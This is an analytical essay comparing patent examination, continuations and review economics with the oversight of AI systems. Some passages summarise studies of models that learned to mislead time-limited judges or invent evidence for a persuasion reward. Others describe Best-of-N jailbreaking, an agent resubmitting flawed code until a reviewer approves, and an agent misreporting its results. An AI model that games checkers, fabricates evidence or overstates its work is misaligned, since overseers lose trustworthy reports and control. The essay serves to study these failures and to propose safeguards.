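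In a reply printed in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team argued that a reward model without the passage is a fair stand-in for real people with little time, because they can't check a long article either. This reasonably describes some hurried judges, but the original paper had presented its training as standard practice and had not mentioned the missing passages.

The objection concerns why the models became misleading. The finding that people were misled still stands, because the human judges could see the passage. The objection also weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there, and a limit on length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The experiment is good evidence that training against a judge who can't check the facts can produce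 persuasive errors, but weak evidence that ordinary training does so.

A newer paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a problem even when the judge had the evidence. In the study, small language models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. Another AI system judged each case as the juror, reporting after each of three rounds how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much that probability rose.

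With a juror who started at 10 percent, training raised the average shift one model achieved from 49 to 86 percentage points. The models also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six, though they invented less when the juror started out neutral. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of winning. It didn't require dishonesty, since honest methods such as logical argument also tended to go with larger shifts.

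Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Deducting reward for each forbidden tactic cut their use by more than half, though it made the models somewhat less persuasive. The deductions worked better against pressure on the juror than against distorted facts, and they relied on another AI system to spot the tactics. The study had no human judges working under time pressure, and the task was to persuade, so it is better evidence of what this kind of reward encourages than of how easily people are fooled.

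### Intent

A patent lawyer who buries a document knows it is there, but a trained model may not detect that anything is wrong. When Wei and colleagues showed models evidence the models had invented and asked whether it was true, the models often classified it as true, and they became worse at recognising invented evidence as training went on. Training them to recognise it made them nearly perfect at doing so but hardly reduced their use of forbidden tactics.

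This matters for oversight because patent law's duty of candour depends on what applicants know. It works, as far as it does, because people can be punished for hiding what they knew. A rule that an AI system must disclose every known flaw in its work would miss the flaws it can't recognise. Methods for catching deliberate deception may miss them too. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding deliberately planted sabotage, but it did little better than guessing on the model they trained themselves.

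Applicants and AI systems differ less than they seem to. Law firms reuse wording that has gotten past examiners, and a young lawyer may copy a vague phrase from a successful application without knowing why it worked. Successful tactics can therefore spread through the profession much as training reinforces them in a model, though more slowly and with more people who might notice.

An AI company can apply the unlimited-time test directly, without judging intent. It could train two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, giving reviewers ten minutes to judge the first copy's work and several hours to judge the second's. Ten-minute reviewers would then assess programs from both trained copies, and experts would check a sample from each. If the reviewers approve more bad programs from the first copy, its training has taught it to exploit the shortage of time.

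The examiners' complaint about late amendments also supports a simpler precaution, which is that a company should base the time for a second review on how much has changed since the reviewer last looked. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on an AI system's program and asks for one correction, and the system sends back a version with half the code rewritten. If the company allows ten minutes for second reviews, most of the new code will be accepted unread.

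## Continuations and repeated attempts

An applicant whose rewritten claims still fail can pay to try again, and as long as she keeps paying, a US examiner can hardly ever reject her application for good. Granting a patent doesn't end the process either, because the owner can keep a related application open and seek more claims. According to Phillips and Schankerman, the European and Chinese patent offices limit how often an applicant may try again, but the US office does not. As Crouch (2026) points out in *The Third Way*, the applicant decides when to stop, either by paying the issue fee or by abandoning the application.

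### Reopening an application or starting a new one

The applicant can either reopen the rejected application with a request for continued examination or file a continuation, which keeps the original filing date.

| | Request for continued examination | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant files | A request in the same application, with new arguments or amended claims | A new application with new claims and the old description |
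| When | Usually after a final rejection | At any time while the earlier application, or another continuation of it, is still open |
| Who examines it | Normally the same examiner | Usually the same examiner, but sometimes another |
| Office fees at the full rate | $1,500 for the first request, $2,860 for each later one | About $2,000, plus a surcharge if it comes late |
| What she can gain | The patent she was already seeking | An additional patent |

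The fees come from the schedule that took effect in January 2025. Lawyers charge more than the patent office does. Righi and Simcoe (2022), in *Patenting Inventions or Inventing Patents*, estimate the total cost of a continuation at roughly $6,500.

A continuation is valuable because it keeps the filing date of the earlier application. Suppose the inventor of the lighted walking stick files in 2020 and mentions in her description that a motion sensor could replace the pressure switch, but her patent claims only the switch. In 2024 a competitor reads the patent, avoids the switch and sells a stick with a motion sensor. If she has kept a continuation open, she can now claim a stick with a motion sensor. The examiner has to judge that claim against what was public before her 2020 filing, so the competitor's stick does not count as prior art. Once the new patent issues, the competitor infringes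 it by continuing to sell the stick.

She can claim only what the original description supports. If it had never mentioned sensors, or had not explained how to use one, the examiner should reject the new claim.

### How many applications come back

Continuations are one of three kinds of continuing application. The others are divisionals, which cover a second invention that the original application also described, and continuations-in-part, which add new material to the description. Filings of continuing applications rose from about 127,000 in fiscal 2017 to 156,000 in fiscal 2023, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent ...* (2025). Total filings stayed at around 650,000 a year, so the share of continuing applications rose from about 20 percent to 24 percent.

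If continuing applications stay near their 2023 level, they and requests for continued examination will together make up nearly half of the 630,000 applications the office forecasts for fiscal 2027. The office will already have at least part of the inventor's description on file for each of these filings. Applicants often file divisionals because an examiner told them to split an application, so not all of these filings are second attempts at the same thing.

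Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that these requests have "ballooned" in 2026, and attributes the trend partly to the office's success in cutting its backlog. That makes sense, because examiners who issue more first office actions will issue more final rejections some months later. Applicants also lost an alternative in December 2024, when the office closed a program that let them have a response to a final rejection considered without the cost and delay of a continued examination request, according to Juristat's *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO*. The rise therefore doesn't show that applicants have become more stubborn, but it does mean that some of the work that left the backlog of new applications is returning as continued examination requests.

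### Do applicants wear examiners down?

The law professors Lemley and Moore made the best-known case against continuations in 2004. They argued that an applicant can wear an examiner down, because the examiner can get rid of a persistent applicant for good only by allowing her claims, and so has little reason to hold out through a third or fourth round. They also argued that applicants use the delay to watch what competitors make and then write claims that cover it, as in the motion sensor example.

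An applicant can legally write claims to cover a competitor's product that the applicant's lawyer learned about while the application was open. Righi and Simcoe quote a 1988 appeals court decision that found "nothing improper, illegal or inequitable" in this practice.

Patent lawyers also defend continuations. The National Association of Patent Practitioners' *Response to Request for Comments* (2006) argued that a competitor who copies the idea behind a claim while avoiding its exact wording is the one behaving badly, and that a continuation lets the inventor respond. It also gave uses that are harder to object to. If an examiner accepts some claims and rejects others, the applicant can patent the accepted claims immediately and keep arguing about the rest. She can also adjust her claims when somebody finds an old document late in the process. The association said there was evidence of abuse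 in no more than a handful of cases. This was weak reassurance, because the association's members earn their living by filing applications and hardly anybody had tried to measure abuse by then.

Some applicants persist because the examiner was wrong. In February 2026 the appeal board fully reversed examiners in 33.9 percent of its decisions, according to the USPTO's *Appeal Statistics* (2026). Applicants appeal when they think they have a good case and can afford to argue it, so this figure isn't the error rate for rejections in general. But a rule that made every first rejection final would leave many such mistakes uncorrected.

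Righi, Cannito and Vladasel (2023), in *Continuing Patent Applications at the USPTO*, studied how applicants use continuing applications by looking at when they filed them, using about 4.6 million original applications from November 2000 to the end of 2018. Filings jumped after examiners announced that they would grant the patent, while rejections made little difference. If applicants mainly wanted another chance at claims they had lost, filings should have jumped after rejections. The jump after the announcement was larger for inventions that drew heavily on science and for companies whose business is licensing their patents or suing over them. Most applicants who file a continuation seem to be securing one patent and then keeping the option to seek another.

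This supports the charge that applicants write claims late, or at least want the option to. It counts against the idea that they use continuations mainly to wear examiners down, but a request for continued examination, which the study treats only as an alternative, is an easier way to do that. Righi and colleagues also found that 27 percent of continuing applications went to a different examiner from the original, so an applicant facing a strict examiner has some chance of getting a more lenient one.

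Matcham and Schankerman's model gives another reason to doubt that examiners give in because they are tired. In the model, a typical junior examiner minds an additional round only as much as losing 0.05 counts, because he has already done most of the searching. His conscience makes him mind knowingly granting a patent in which every claim is bad as much as losing 2.25 counts. When Matcham and Schankerman cut this reluctance to 15 percent of its estimated strength, the share of patents with at least one bad claim rose from 19 to 89 percent. But the model treats each application separately and leaves out the quota an examiner must meet across all his cases, which is what would put pressure on a tired examiner.

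### Claims that follow a technical standard

Researchers can't easily prove that an applicant wrote a claim to fit somebody else's product, because they would need to know which product she had in mind and when she learned of it. Righi and Simcoe avoided this problem by studying technical standards, such as the published rules that let phones from different makers connect to the same network. Several organisations that write these standards require their members to declare any patents that using the standard might infringe, which links each declared patent to a technology. The standard's publication date shows when the design was settled.

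Each declared patent had a matched control, a similar patent that nobody had declared. Righi and Simcoe compared how the chance of a continuation changed in the two groups when the standard came out, a method called difference in differences. As an invented example, suppose owners filed 10 continuations a year for every 100 patents in each group before the standard came out, then 22 for the declared patents and 12 for the controls. Judging by the controls, filings for the declared patents would probably have risen to about 12 anyway, so Righi and Simcoe would attribute the other 10 to the standard.

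Righi and Simcoe (2023), in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, found that publication of a standard raised the chance of a continuation by 80 to 121 percent. Owners of the declared patents filed 84 percent of their continuations after the standard was public. The effect of publication was largest for companies that earn most of their revenue from licensing. It was also larger when the original application had gone to a lenient examiner, as one would expect if applicants return more often when they think the examiner will say yes.

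The wording of the claims also supports this. Righi and Simcoe compared continuations filed after a standard with their parent applications, which were filed before it. The continuations' claims resembled one another more than the parents' claims did, so the applicants seem to have been converging on the same text. Continuations were also more likely than original applications to end up in court.

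None of this shows that the late claims were invalid, since a claim can fit a competitor's product and still describe something the applicant invented first. It also doesn't show that the standards infringe the claims, which only a court can decide. An earlier study by Lemley and Simcoe found that declared patents won on infringement about as often as other patents in lawsuits that reached a judgment, though owners may have settled their strongest cases. Standards are also an extreme case, because a claim that covers one can earn royalties from an entire industry. That gives applicants far more reason to rewrite their claims than they would have for an ordinary product.

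### How well the office checks the repeats

An examiner who receives a continuation has to compare the new claims with those the applicant already owns, a step that doesn't arise with a first application. If the claims are the same, or only an obvious variation, the examiner should issue a double patenting rejection. The applicant can often overcome it with a terminal disclaimer, a promise that the later patent will expire with the earlier one.

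Examiners seem to miss many of these overlaps. The office reviewed a sample of applications that examiners had decided to allow, all from large patent families, and found that examiners might have missed a double patenting rejection in nearly 22 percent, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* (2025). About 60 percent of those applicants then filed at least one terminal disclaimer, and about 30 percent made an amendment. Most of the large families were in electrical fields, although critics usually complain about drug companies.

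The Inspector General looked at how the office handles errors that its own reviewers find in continuing applications. Of 65 office actions with errors, supervisors had left 23 (35 percent) uncorrected. For 51 of the errors, the auditors found no evidence that anyone had coached the examiner. They projected that about 1,040 of the 2,938 errors found from fiscal 2021 to 2023 went uncorrected. Because the sample was small, the true share could be about 12 percentage points higher or lower. Managers said that applicants had resolved some of the errors by amending or cancelling claims.

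The uncorrected errors hurt applicants at least as often as they helped them. They included 15 cases in which the examiner wrongly rejected a claim and 10 in which a patent issued despite a rejection the examiner should have made. An applicant who receives a wrong rejection has to pay for another round of argument or give up part of the claim, so the office's own errors cause some repeated attempts. The Inspector General also found that the office leaves double patenting errors, the mistake most particular to continuations, out of its annual quality figures, so it publishes no regular measure of them.

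### Attempts to limit the retries

Before 1995, a US patent lasted 17 years from the day the office granted it, and applications stayed secret until then. An applicant could file one continuation after another for years, wait until an industry had built its factories around the technology, and then surface with a new patent that had its full term ahead of it. Lawyers called these submarine patents. Two reforms ended the worst abuses. The term now runs for 20 years from the first filing, so a patent from a continuation filed in year 15 lasts at most five years. Since 2000, the office has also published most applications after 18 months.

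Righi and colleagues report that before the change in patent term, up to 90 percent of patents from continuations came from families in which the applicant had abandoned every earlier application. The share fell below 20 percent soon after the change. Continuation filings also declined for a while, but they have since recovered because an applicant can still take a first patent and keep writing claims. Competitors can read the description once it is published, but they can't tell which claims the applicant will eventually draw from it.

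In 2006 the patent office proposed limiting how many times an applicant could try again. The final rules, issued in 2007, allowed two continuations and one request for continued examination. An applicant who wanted more had to explain why she could not have submitted the new material earlier. Triantafyllos Tafas, the inventor of a diagnostic microscope, and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline both sued to stop the rules. *Dr. Tafas Files Declaratory Judgment Action to Block Implementation of Continuation Rules*, a post on the patent law blog Patently-O, predicted that Tafas would probably lose because the rules still allowed further filings by anyone with a good reason.

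He won in 2008, when a federal district court held that the office may make procedural rules but had no authority to change applicants' substantive rights. A panel of the appeals court partly disagreed in 2009, though it too rejected the limit on continuations. The full court then set aside the panel's decision so it could rehear the case, but the office withdrew the rules before the rehearing. No appeals court decision now in force settles whether the office could impose a milder limit, but Congress certainly could.

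Matcham and Schankerman used their model to estimate what a limit on the number of rounds would do. The table gives results from the 2023 version of their paper. A limit of two rounds is equivalent to abolishing requests for continued examination.

| Rule | Inventors who don't apply | Average overstatement of the invention | Patents with at least one bad claim | Abandoned applications with at least one good claim |
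|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, as now | 6.3% | 8.0% | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| $50,000 fee per round | 12.2% | 5.9% | 17.7% | 39.8% |
| Three rounds | 27.2% | 3.6% | 15.9% | 49.2% |
| Two rounds | 51.1% | 0.8% | 11.9% | 56.1% |
| One round | 79.6% | −2.3% | 0.5% | 91.7% |

Limits on the number of rounds work mostly by changing what applicants ask for. An applicant with unlimited rounds loses little by starting with a claim that is too broad, because she can narrow it later. If she has only one chance, she asks for slightly less than she invented. Almost all the resulting patents are sound, but four out of five inventors no longer apply, and most of the applications that fail contain something that deserved a patent.

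Matcham and Schankerman estimate that allowing only one round would cut the net social cost of patent screening, $25.5 billion a year, by 45 percent. A newer version of their abstract puts the current cost at $24.7 billion. The saving depends on how much the public loses when inventors can't get patents, and nobody can observe inventions that were never made. Real applicants might also find ways around a limit. In 2006 the practitioners' association predicted that applicants would file more applications at the start and appeal more often. It also thought some would deliberately put a defect in the first application so that the examiner could not allow it too early.

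The 2008 decision left the office free to charge fees, and it now charges extra for late continuations. Since January 2025, an applicant has paid an additional $2,700 for a continuing application filed more than six years after her earliest filing date, or $4,000 if it is filed after more than nine years. The practitioners' association had suggested charging extra for later continuations instead of abolishing them. In *Strategic Prosecution in 2026*, the law firm Sterne Kessler says higher fees may push companies towards fewer but stronger families of continuations.

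The surcharges are probably too small to change much in the highest-stakes cases. In the simulations, a fee of $50,000 per round reduced the average number of rounds only from 2.5 to 2.4, and the fee would have to be $600,000 to match the effect of abolishing requests for continued examination. The surcharges also depend on an application's age, not on how many applications came before it, so an applicant who files five continuations in the first six years pays no surcharge.

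### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose an overseer wrongly accepts a bad piece of work with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that he refuses it once is 1 − *p*, and the chance that he refuses it *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that he accepts it at least once is therefore

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an examiner wrongly approves a bad application 10 percent of the time, the application has a 41 percent chance of getting through within five attempts and a 65 percent chance within ten. A more accurate overseer only delays this result. The applicant needs seven attempts for an even chance of approval when the error rate is 10 percent, and 69 when it is 1 percent.

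The cost is what stops her. She needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so if each attempt costs *c*, she can expect to spend *c*/*p*. At $6,500 for each continuation and an error rate of 10 percent, that is $65,000, which is little compared with the value of a drug patent but more than a patent on most walking sticks is worth.

Retries also help good work get accepted after an overseer has wrongly refused it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applications are bad, and on each attempt the examiner accepts 10 percent of the bad ones and 90 percent of the good ones (again, invented rates). Every applicant keeps trying until she succeeds or reaches the limit.

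| Attempts allowed | Good applications accepted | Bad applications accepted | Share of patents that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 30 | 5% |
| 2 | 693 | 57 | 8% |
| 3 | 699 | 81 | 10% |
| 5 | 700 | 123 | 15% |
| 10 | 700 | 195 | 22% |

Allowing a second attempt rescues 63 good applications and lets in 27 bad ones, which may well be worth it. A third attempt rescues 6 and lets in 24. A fourth rescues almost none and lets in 22. A system that makes random mistakes should therefore allow a second attempt but be much stricter about allowing a fourth.

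The formula exaggerates the danger if some bad applications have no chance of success. Suppose half of them have a 20 percent chance on each attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 10 percent on the first attempt, but after ten attempts only 45 percent of the bad applications have succeeded, and the total can never pass 50 percent. Patent applicants also usually narrow a claim before resubmitting it, so an examiner who accepts it on the third attempt may be right. In Matcham and Schankerman's simulations, this narrowing removes most of the bad claims.

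### An overseer who remembers

In the example, 30 percent of the applications are bad at the start. Of those the examiner has refused once, 79 percent are bad (270 out of 340), and of those he has refused twice, 97 percent are. An overseer can therefore learn a lot about a submission from how many times he has already refused it, even before he reads it.

If an examiner's error rate stays constant, an applicant who keeps resubmitting a bad application will almost certainly succeed eventually. The examiner can limit this risk by checking harder each time. Suppose his chance of wrongly accepting the application is 10 percent on the first attempt and halves with each later one, to 5 percent, then 2.5 and so on. The chance that it is ever accepted can't exceed the sum of these chances, which stays below 20 percent however many times the applicant tries.

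If the overseer's mistakes come from a fixed misunderstanding rather than chance, memory matters less. He will give the same answer to the same claim, so an applicant gains nothing by repeating it. She has to vary the claim until she finds a version he misjudges, and the reasons given in each rejection help her choose the next version. Unlike in the formula, her chances may improve with each attempt.

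The patent system makes poor use of what examiners remember. An examiner who has rejected an application three times still has to give reasons for rejecting it a fourth time, because earlier rejections are not grounds for a new one. When a continuation arrives, the examiner usually knows the description already, which should help him examine it more thoroughly. But he receives the same credit for a continuation as for an unfamiliar application, and observers told Righi and Simcoe privately that examiners are more generous with continuations because they like the easy work.

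If an examiner treated every earlier rejection as evidence against the applicant, he would also penalize honest inventors who had understood the objection and fixed the problem.

### AI systems that retry until a checker accepts

The formula fits some AI systems better than it fits patents. Suppose a company lets an AI agent change its software whenever an AI reviewer approves, and the reviewer wrongly approves 5 percent of flawed changes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same code may pass on one run and fail on another. An agent that submits a flawed change 30 times overnight has a 79 percent chance of being approved at least once. If each review costs 20 cents, getting a flawed change approved costs $4 on average, compared with $65,000 for the persistent patent applicant. Unless the company saves earlier verdicts, the reviewer has no record of having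 seen the change before.

The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. Developers often have a model write many solutions to a problem and keep one that passes a set of tests, a method called resampling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined its limits in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability *r*, correct solutions always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability *f*. The chance that a solution which passed is correct is

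> *r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so making more of them raises the chance that something will pass but not the chance that what passes is correct. If the model solves a problem 20 percent of the time and the tests let through 5 percent of wrong solutions, 83 percent of the solutions that pass are correct. If it solves a harder problem once in a thousand tries, only 2 percent are. Passing is therefore the weakest evidence of a correct solution on problems that a model seems to solve only after hundreds of attempts, just as the fourth round of patent applications contains hardly any good ones.

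Stroebl and colleagues found this on two standard sets of programming problems, using the usual tests as the checker and a more thorough set to identify the correct solutions. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the usual tests. No amount of resampling could bring a weak enough model up to a strong model's first-attempt accuracy. When they counted a wrong solution as worse than no solution, the best number of attempts was sometimes below ten. They tested models from 2024, and current ones would solve most of these problems straight away, but the formula applies to any model working on problems hard enough for it.

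Small variations can get a request past a checker that would refuse the original. Hughes, Price and colleagues showed this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), where the checker was a chatbot's own training to refuse harmful requests. They sent each request repeatedly with random changes, such as shuffled letters and odd capitals, until the chatbot complied. A reviewer that checked only for exact duplicates would not have stopped them. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, they succeeded on 89 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 78 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose more slowly with further attempts than it would have if every request had had the same chance, presumably because some requests were much harder to get through than others.

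The main lesson for a company from the patent system here is that it should count attempts and make the count visible. A person who sees one approved change will judge it differently if she knows that the reviewer refused 29 earlier versions. The agent should also have to say which objection each new version answers. The reviewer should reconsider a version that fixes a bug he pointed out, but give the same verdict as before to one that only renames variables. After several refusals, the company could require a more thorough review or send the work to a person, which follows the arithmetic of the overseer who checks harder each time.

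Late claims have a looser parallel in AI work. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a program faster without using more memory. The agent makes it faster but doubles the memory, then reports that it has "improved performance". The report is true, but the agent wrote it after seeing the results, as the inventor wrote her claim after seeing the competitor's stick. A patent applicant may do this as long as her original description supports the claim. The company can be stricter: it can write down what would count as success before the work starts and have the reviewer judge the result against that.

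## How much review is worth paying for

Longer searches and stricter checks on repeated attempts would prevent some wrong grants, but they cost money, and most patents never earn a royalty. Lemley (2001) argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that the office is therefore right to examine quickly and let some bad patents through. Economists call people rationally ignorant when finding something out would cost them more than the knowledge is worth.

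### Lemley's argument

Lemley's first premise is that owners rarely use their patents against anyone. About two million US patents were in force when he wrote, and owners filed about 1,600 lawsuits a year over at most 2,000 of them. Only about 100 cases a year reached trial. Nobody knew how many patents earned royalties, but Lemley guessed that owners sued over or licensed about 5 percent. Owners let nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early by not paying the renewal fees.

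He also assumed that a bad patent does little harm until its owner enforces it. Companies get patents to impress investors, or to trade with rivals who hold hundreds of their own, and both groups know that any given patent might be invalid. Most companies don't search for other people's patents before launching a product, so an unenforced patent rarely deters them.

The few patents that matter get a second, much better examination. If a dispute reaches court, lawyers and experts spend hundreds or even thousands of hours on whether the patent is valid, compared with the 18 hours Lemley estimated the examiner spends.

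He then estimated what would happen if the office doubled that to 36. He assumed that the cost of a new application, including the applicant's lawyer, would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, and that both applications and patents would fall by 10 percent. Total spending on applications would then rise by $1.52 billion a year. Lawsuits and licence negotiations cost $2.62 billion a year, so 10 percent fewer patents would save $262 million, just over a sixth of the added spending.

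The 10 percent was a guess, so Lemley tried more generous figures. Courts struck down 46 percent of the patents whose validity they ruled on. If the extra hours kept that share of patents out of all lawsuits and licence deals, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the cost. The extra hours would break even at about 58 percent. Lemley also considered owners who use bad patents to collect payments from companies that would rather settle than fight. He put the avoidable part of these payments at no more than $443 million a year. Together with the original saving, that would cover less than half the cost.

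### Frakes and Wasserman's reply

In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) replaced Lemley's main guesses with estimates from 3.9 million applications. They again compared examiners at different pay grades and found that owners went to court over applications decided at GS-14 about 1.8 times as often as over those decided at GS-7. They used such differences to calculate the effects of doubling all examiners' hours.

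| Effect of doubling examination hours | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
| Fall in litigation | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Added cost per year | $1.52 billion, including applicants' lawyers | $660 million, patent office only |
| Saved on disputes | $262 million | $603 million |
| Saved on applicants' lawyers | None | $301 million |
| Net result | $1.26 billion loss | $244 million gain |

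The office would need about 7.7 million more examiner hours a year, which would cost roughly $1,500 per application. Frakes and Wasserman multiplied examiners' salaries by 2.04 to cover benefits, office space and other overheads. In their online appendix they also tried multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5, which by simple proportion would put the total cost at about $490 million or $810 million.

On the savings side, Frakes and Wasserman expected about 2,400 fewer patent disputes in court, at an average of $235,000 each. That average is far below the cost of a trial because most cases settle early. Since lawsuits come years after examination, they discounted the savings by 3 percent a year, which left $491 million. Fewer challenges before the patent office's own board would save another $112 million. They also predicted that examiners with more time would need 0.56 fewer office actions per application,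 which would save applicants the remaining $301 million in legal bills.

The conclusion depends on that last prediction. Without it, the savings are $603 million and the cost is $660 million. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, questions whether more time would lead to fewer office actions and notes that the estimate leaves out the wider harm from wrong grants, such as higher prices and inventions that others are afraid to build on. If that harm exceeds $57 million a year, doubling the hours pays for itself even without the savings on lawyers. That seems likely, but the estimated fall in patents is also uncertain. It corresponds to a drop of 19 percentage points in the grant rate, in the upper half of the 9 to 24 points that Frakes and Wasserman estimated earlier.

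Doubling the hours pays only if extra examination is both cheaper and more effective than Lemley thought. Their 44 percent fall in his $2.62 billion of disputes and licences would save about $1.15 billion, which is less than his cost of $1.52 billion. Keeping his 10 percent fall but using their cost of $660 million also leaves a loss. This comparison is crude, since it mixes prices from different years. The disagreement is partly about whether a more careful examiner makes more or less work for the applicant's lawyer, and there is little direct evidence on that.

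### Why lawsuits miss bad patents

Lemley's argument also depends on somebody challenging the bad patents that matter. The economist Joseph Farrell and the law professor Robert Merges doubted that this would happen in a 2004 article. According to a 2004 IPBiz blog post, *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO*, they concluded that there is often "a grave imbalance of incentives" between a patent's owner and a possible challenger.

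Suppose the lighted walking stick patent is bad and ten manufacturers would each pay $100,000 in royalties over its life. A court challenge costs $500,000 and has an 80 percent chance of success. Together the ten would save $800,000 on average, so the challenge is worth bringing. But a manufacturer that sued alone would save only $80,000 on average, and if it won, the other nine would benefit without paying. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. The royalty may also matter less to them than its size suggests, because if all ten pay it, they can all raise their prices and pass most of it on to customers. The owner stands to lose $1 million, so it has good reason to spend heavily on a defence.

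A bad patent can therefore do considerable harm without ever reaching a judge. For patents that were litigated, Lemley himself reported an average of 8.6 years between the grant and the final decision on validity.

He also saw that his argument fails if courts defer to the hurried examination it defends, so he wanted them to stop requiring "clear and convincing evidence" against a patent. The Hamilton Project's *Aligning Patent Presumptions with the Reality of Patent Review* similarly argues that the presumption of validity prevents a second look that would often be worthwhile. An office can save effort on the first review by relying on a second one, but only if the second reviewer doesn't defer to the first.

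### Critics of the "bad patent" premise

Some patent lawyers reject the whole debate. In IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the site's founder, Gene Quinn, calls it irrational to expect perfection from an examination when challengers spend $1 million or more to invalidate a patent. He argues that spending twice as much on the application would not help the patent survive such a challenge. The article also raises the question of whose standard makes a patent bad. Courts have changed the rules on eligible subject matter, so a patent can be valid when the office grants it and invalid a few years later.

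Quinn agrees with Lemley about perfection, and Frakes and Wasserman don't expect it either. They claim only that more time would prevent some wrong grants. The objection about standards is stronger for patents on software and medical tests, where the law changed most, than for a walking stick that somebody patented in 1931.

The article's best criticism is that counting avoided lawsuits as savings makes every missing patent look like a benefit. By that measure, an office that granted nothing would save the entire cost of patent litigation. Frakes and Wasserman's evidence from foreign patent offices partly meets this criticism, because it suggests that the patents prevented by extra scrutiny are weaker than average. But extra scrutiny would presumably stop some good patents too, and their calculation leaves out the value of inventions that people would then not make.

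### When to stop reviewing

Doubling every examiner's hours is a clumsy proposal to argue about, because the nineteenth hour may be well worth paying for even if the thirty-sixth is not. The general rule is to add review time until the next hour costs more than the loss it prevents. Let *b* be the chance that an application is bad, *L* the loss if the office grants a bad one, *d* the amount by which one more hour lowers the chance of granting it, and *w* the cost of an hour. The examiner should continue as long as

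> *b* × *L* × *d* > *w*

Suppose 30 percent of applications are bad, an hour of examination costs $100, and each hour exposes 5 percent of the bad applications not yet caught. These numbers, and the ones below, are invented. If a wrongly granted walking stick patent would cost the public $20,000, the first hour prevents an average loss of $300 and the twenty-second prevents $102. The twenty-third would prevent only $97, less than the hour costs, so the examiner should stop after 22 hours. For a drug patent that would cost the public $20 million, the examiner should continue for 157 hours.

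| Loss from a wrong grant | Hours worth spending | Bad applications that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0 | 100% |
| $20,000 (walking stick) | 22 | 32% |
| $200,000 | 67 | 3% |
| $20 million (drug) | 157 | 0.03% |

The drug patent matters a thousand times as much as the walking stick patent but deserves only about seven times as many hours of review, because an examiner finds less in each hour than in the one before.

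The possibility of a later challenge matters mostly for low-stakes applications. If a court would catch half of all wrong grants before they did any harm, the review time worth paying for would fall from 22 hours to 8 for the walking stick and from 157 to 143 for the drug patent. Lemley's argument therefore justifies hurrying through unimportant applications but gives little reason to hurry through important ones.

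It is hard to tell the drug from the walking stick before review. Suppose one application in every 100 is for the drug and the other 99 are for walking sticks. If the office can't tell them apart, the average loss from a wrong grant is about $220,000, and the office should spend 69 hours on each application, or 6,900 in total. If it can, it needs only about 2,300 hours in total, even though it spends more than twice as long on the drug.

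### Drug patents

The patent office could often tell which medical patents are likely to matter enough to deserve closer review. Drug companies list the patents on each approved drug with the Food and Drug Administration, in a register called the Orange Book. If a maker of cheaper generic copies challenges a listed patent and the owner sues, the agency generally can't approve the copy for up to 30 months, so a bad patent can keep prices high before any court has reviewed it.

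*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) studies whether examiners need more time for drug patents. It separates patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as a new dosage or a slow-release capsule. Examiners can search for an active ingredient by its exact chemical structure. For a slow-release capsule, they have to work out whether a skilled chemist would have thought of making one, and hurried examiners tend to skip that kind of argument.

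The study compared the patents each examiner granted in the year before and the year after a promotion, and judged their quality by whether the European Patent Office had also granted a patent on the same invention. Among 948 secondary patents, the European success rate fell by 9.7 percentage points after a promotion, from an average of about 86 percent. Among 162 patents on active ingredients, it fell by 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Success rates had not been falling before the promotions. When the office gave every examiner two extra hours in 2010, European success rose for secondary patents but not for active ingredients. This supports the explanation that time made the difference, because the extra hours were unrelated to promotions.

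Frakes and Wasserman then estimated the effects of giving examiners 50 percent more time for one year's secondary patents. Generic versions would arrive a combined 16.9 years earlier across all the affected drugs. The savings on litigation alone would exceed the cost of the extra hours, and the gains to patients and other buyers would be far larger. But earlier competition also reduces what companies earn from new drugs, so they may develop fewer of them. Frakes and Wasserman say that whether the change is worthwhile depends on how large that loss is. The quality of the promoted examiners' patents also gradually rose again within a year. The examiners may have been learning to work faster, in which case a permanent increase in review time would help less than the initial drop suggests.

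Tu and Lemley (2022), in *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents*, doubt that more hours would help. They looked at every Orange Book patent lawsuit that ended in a ruling and found that courts had invalidated 142 patents and upheld 404, an invalidation rate of 26 percent. Applicants seemed to know early which patents would matter, since they had paid for fast-track examination for about 60 percent of the patents that ended up in court, compared with under 3 percent of ordinary patents in the same field. These applicants were also more likely to argue with the examiner than to narrow their claims.

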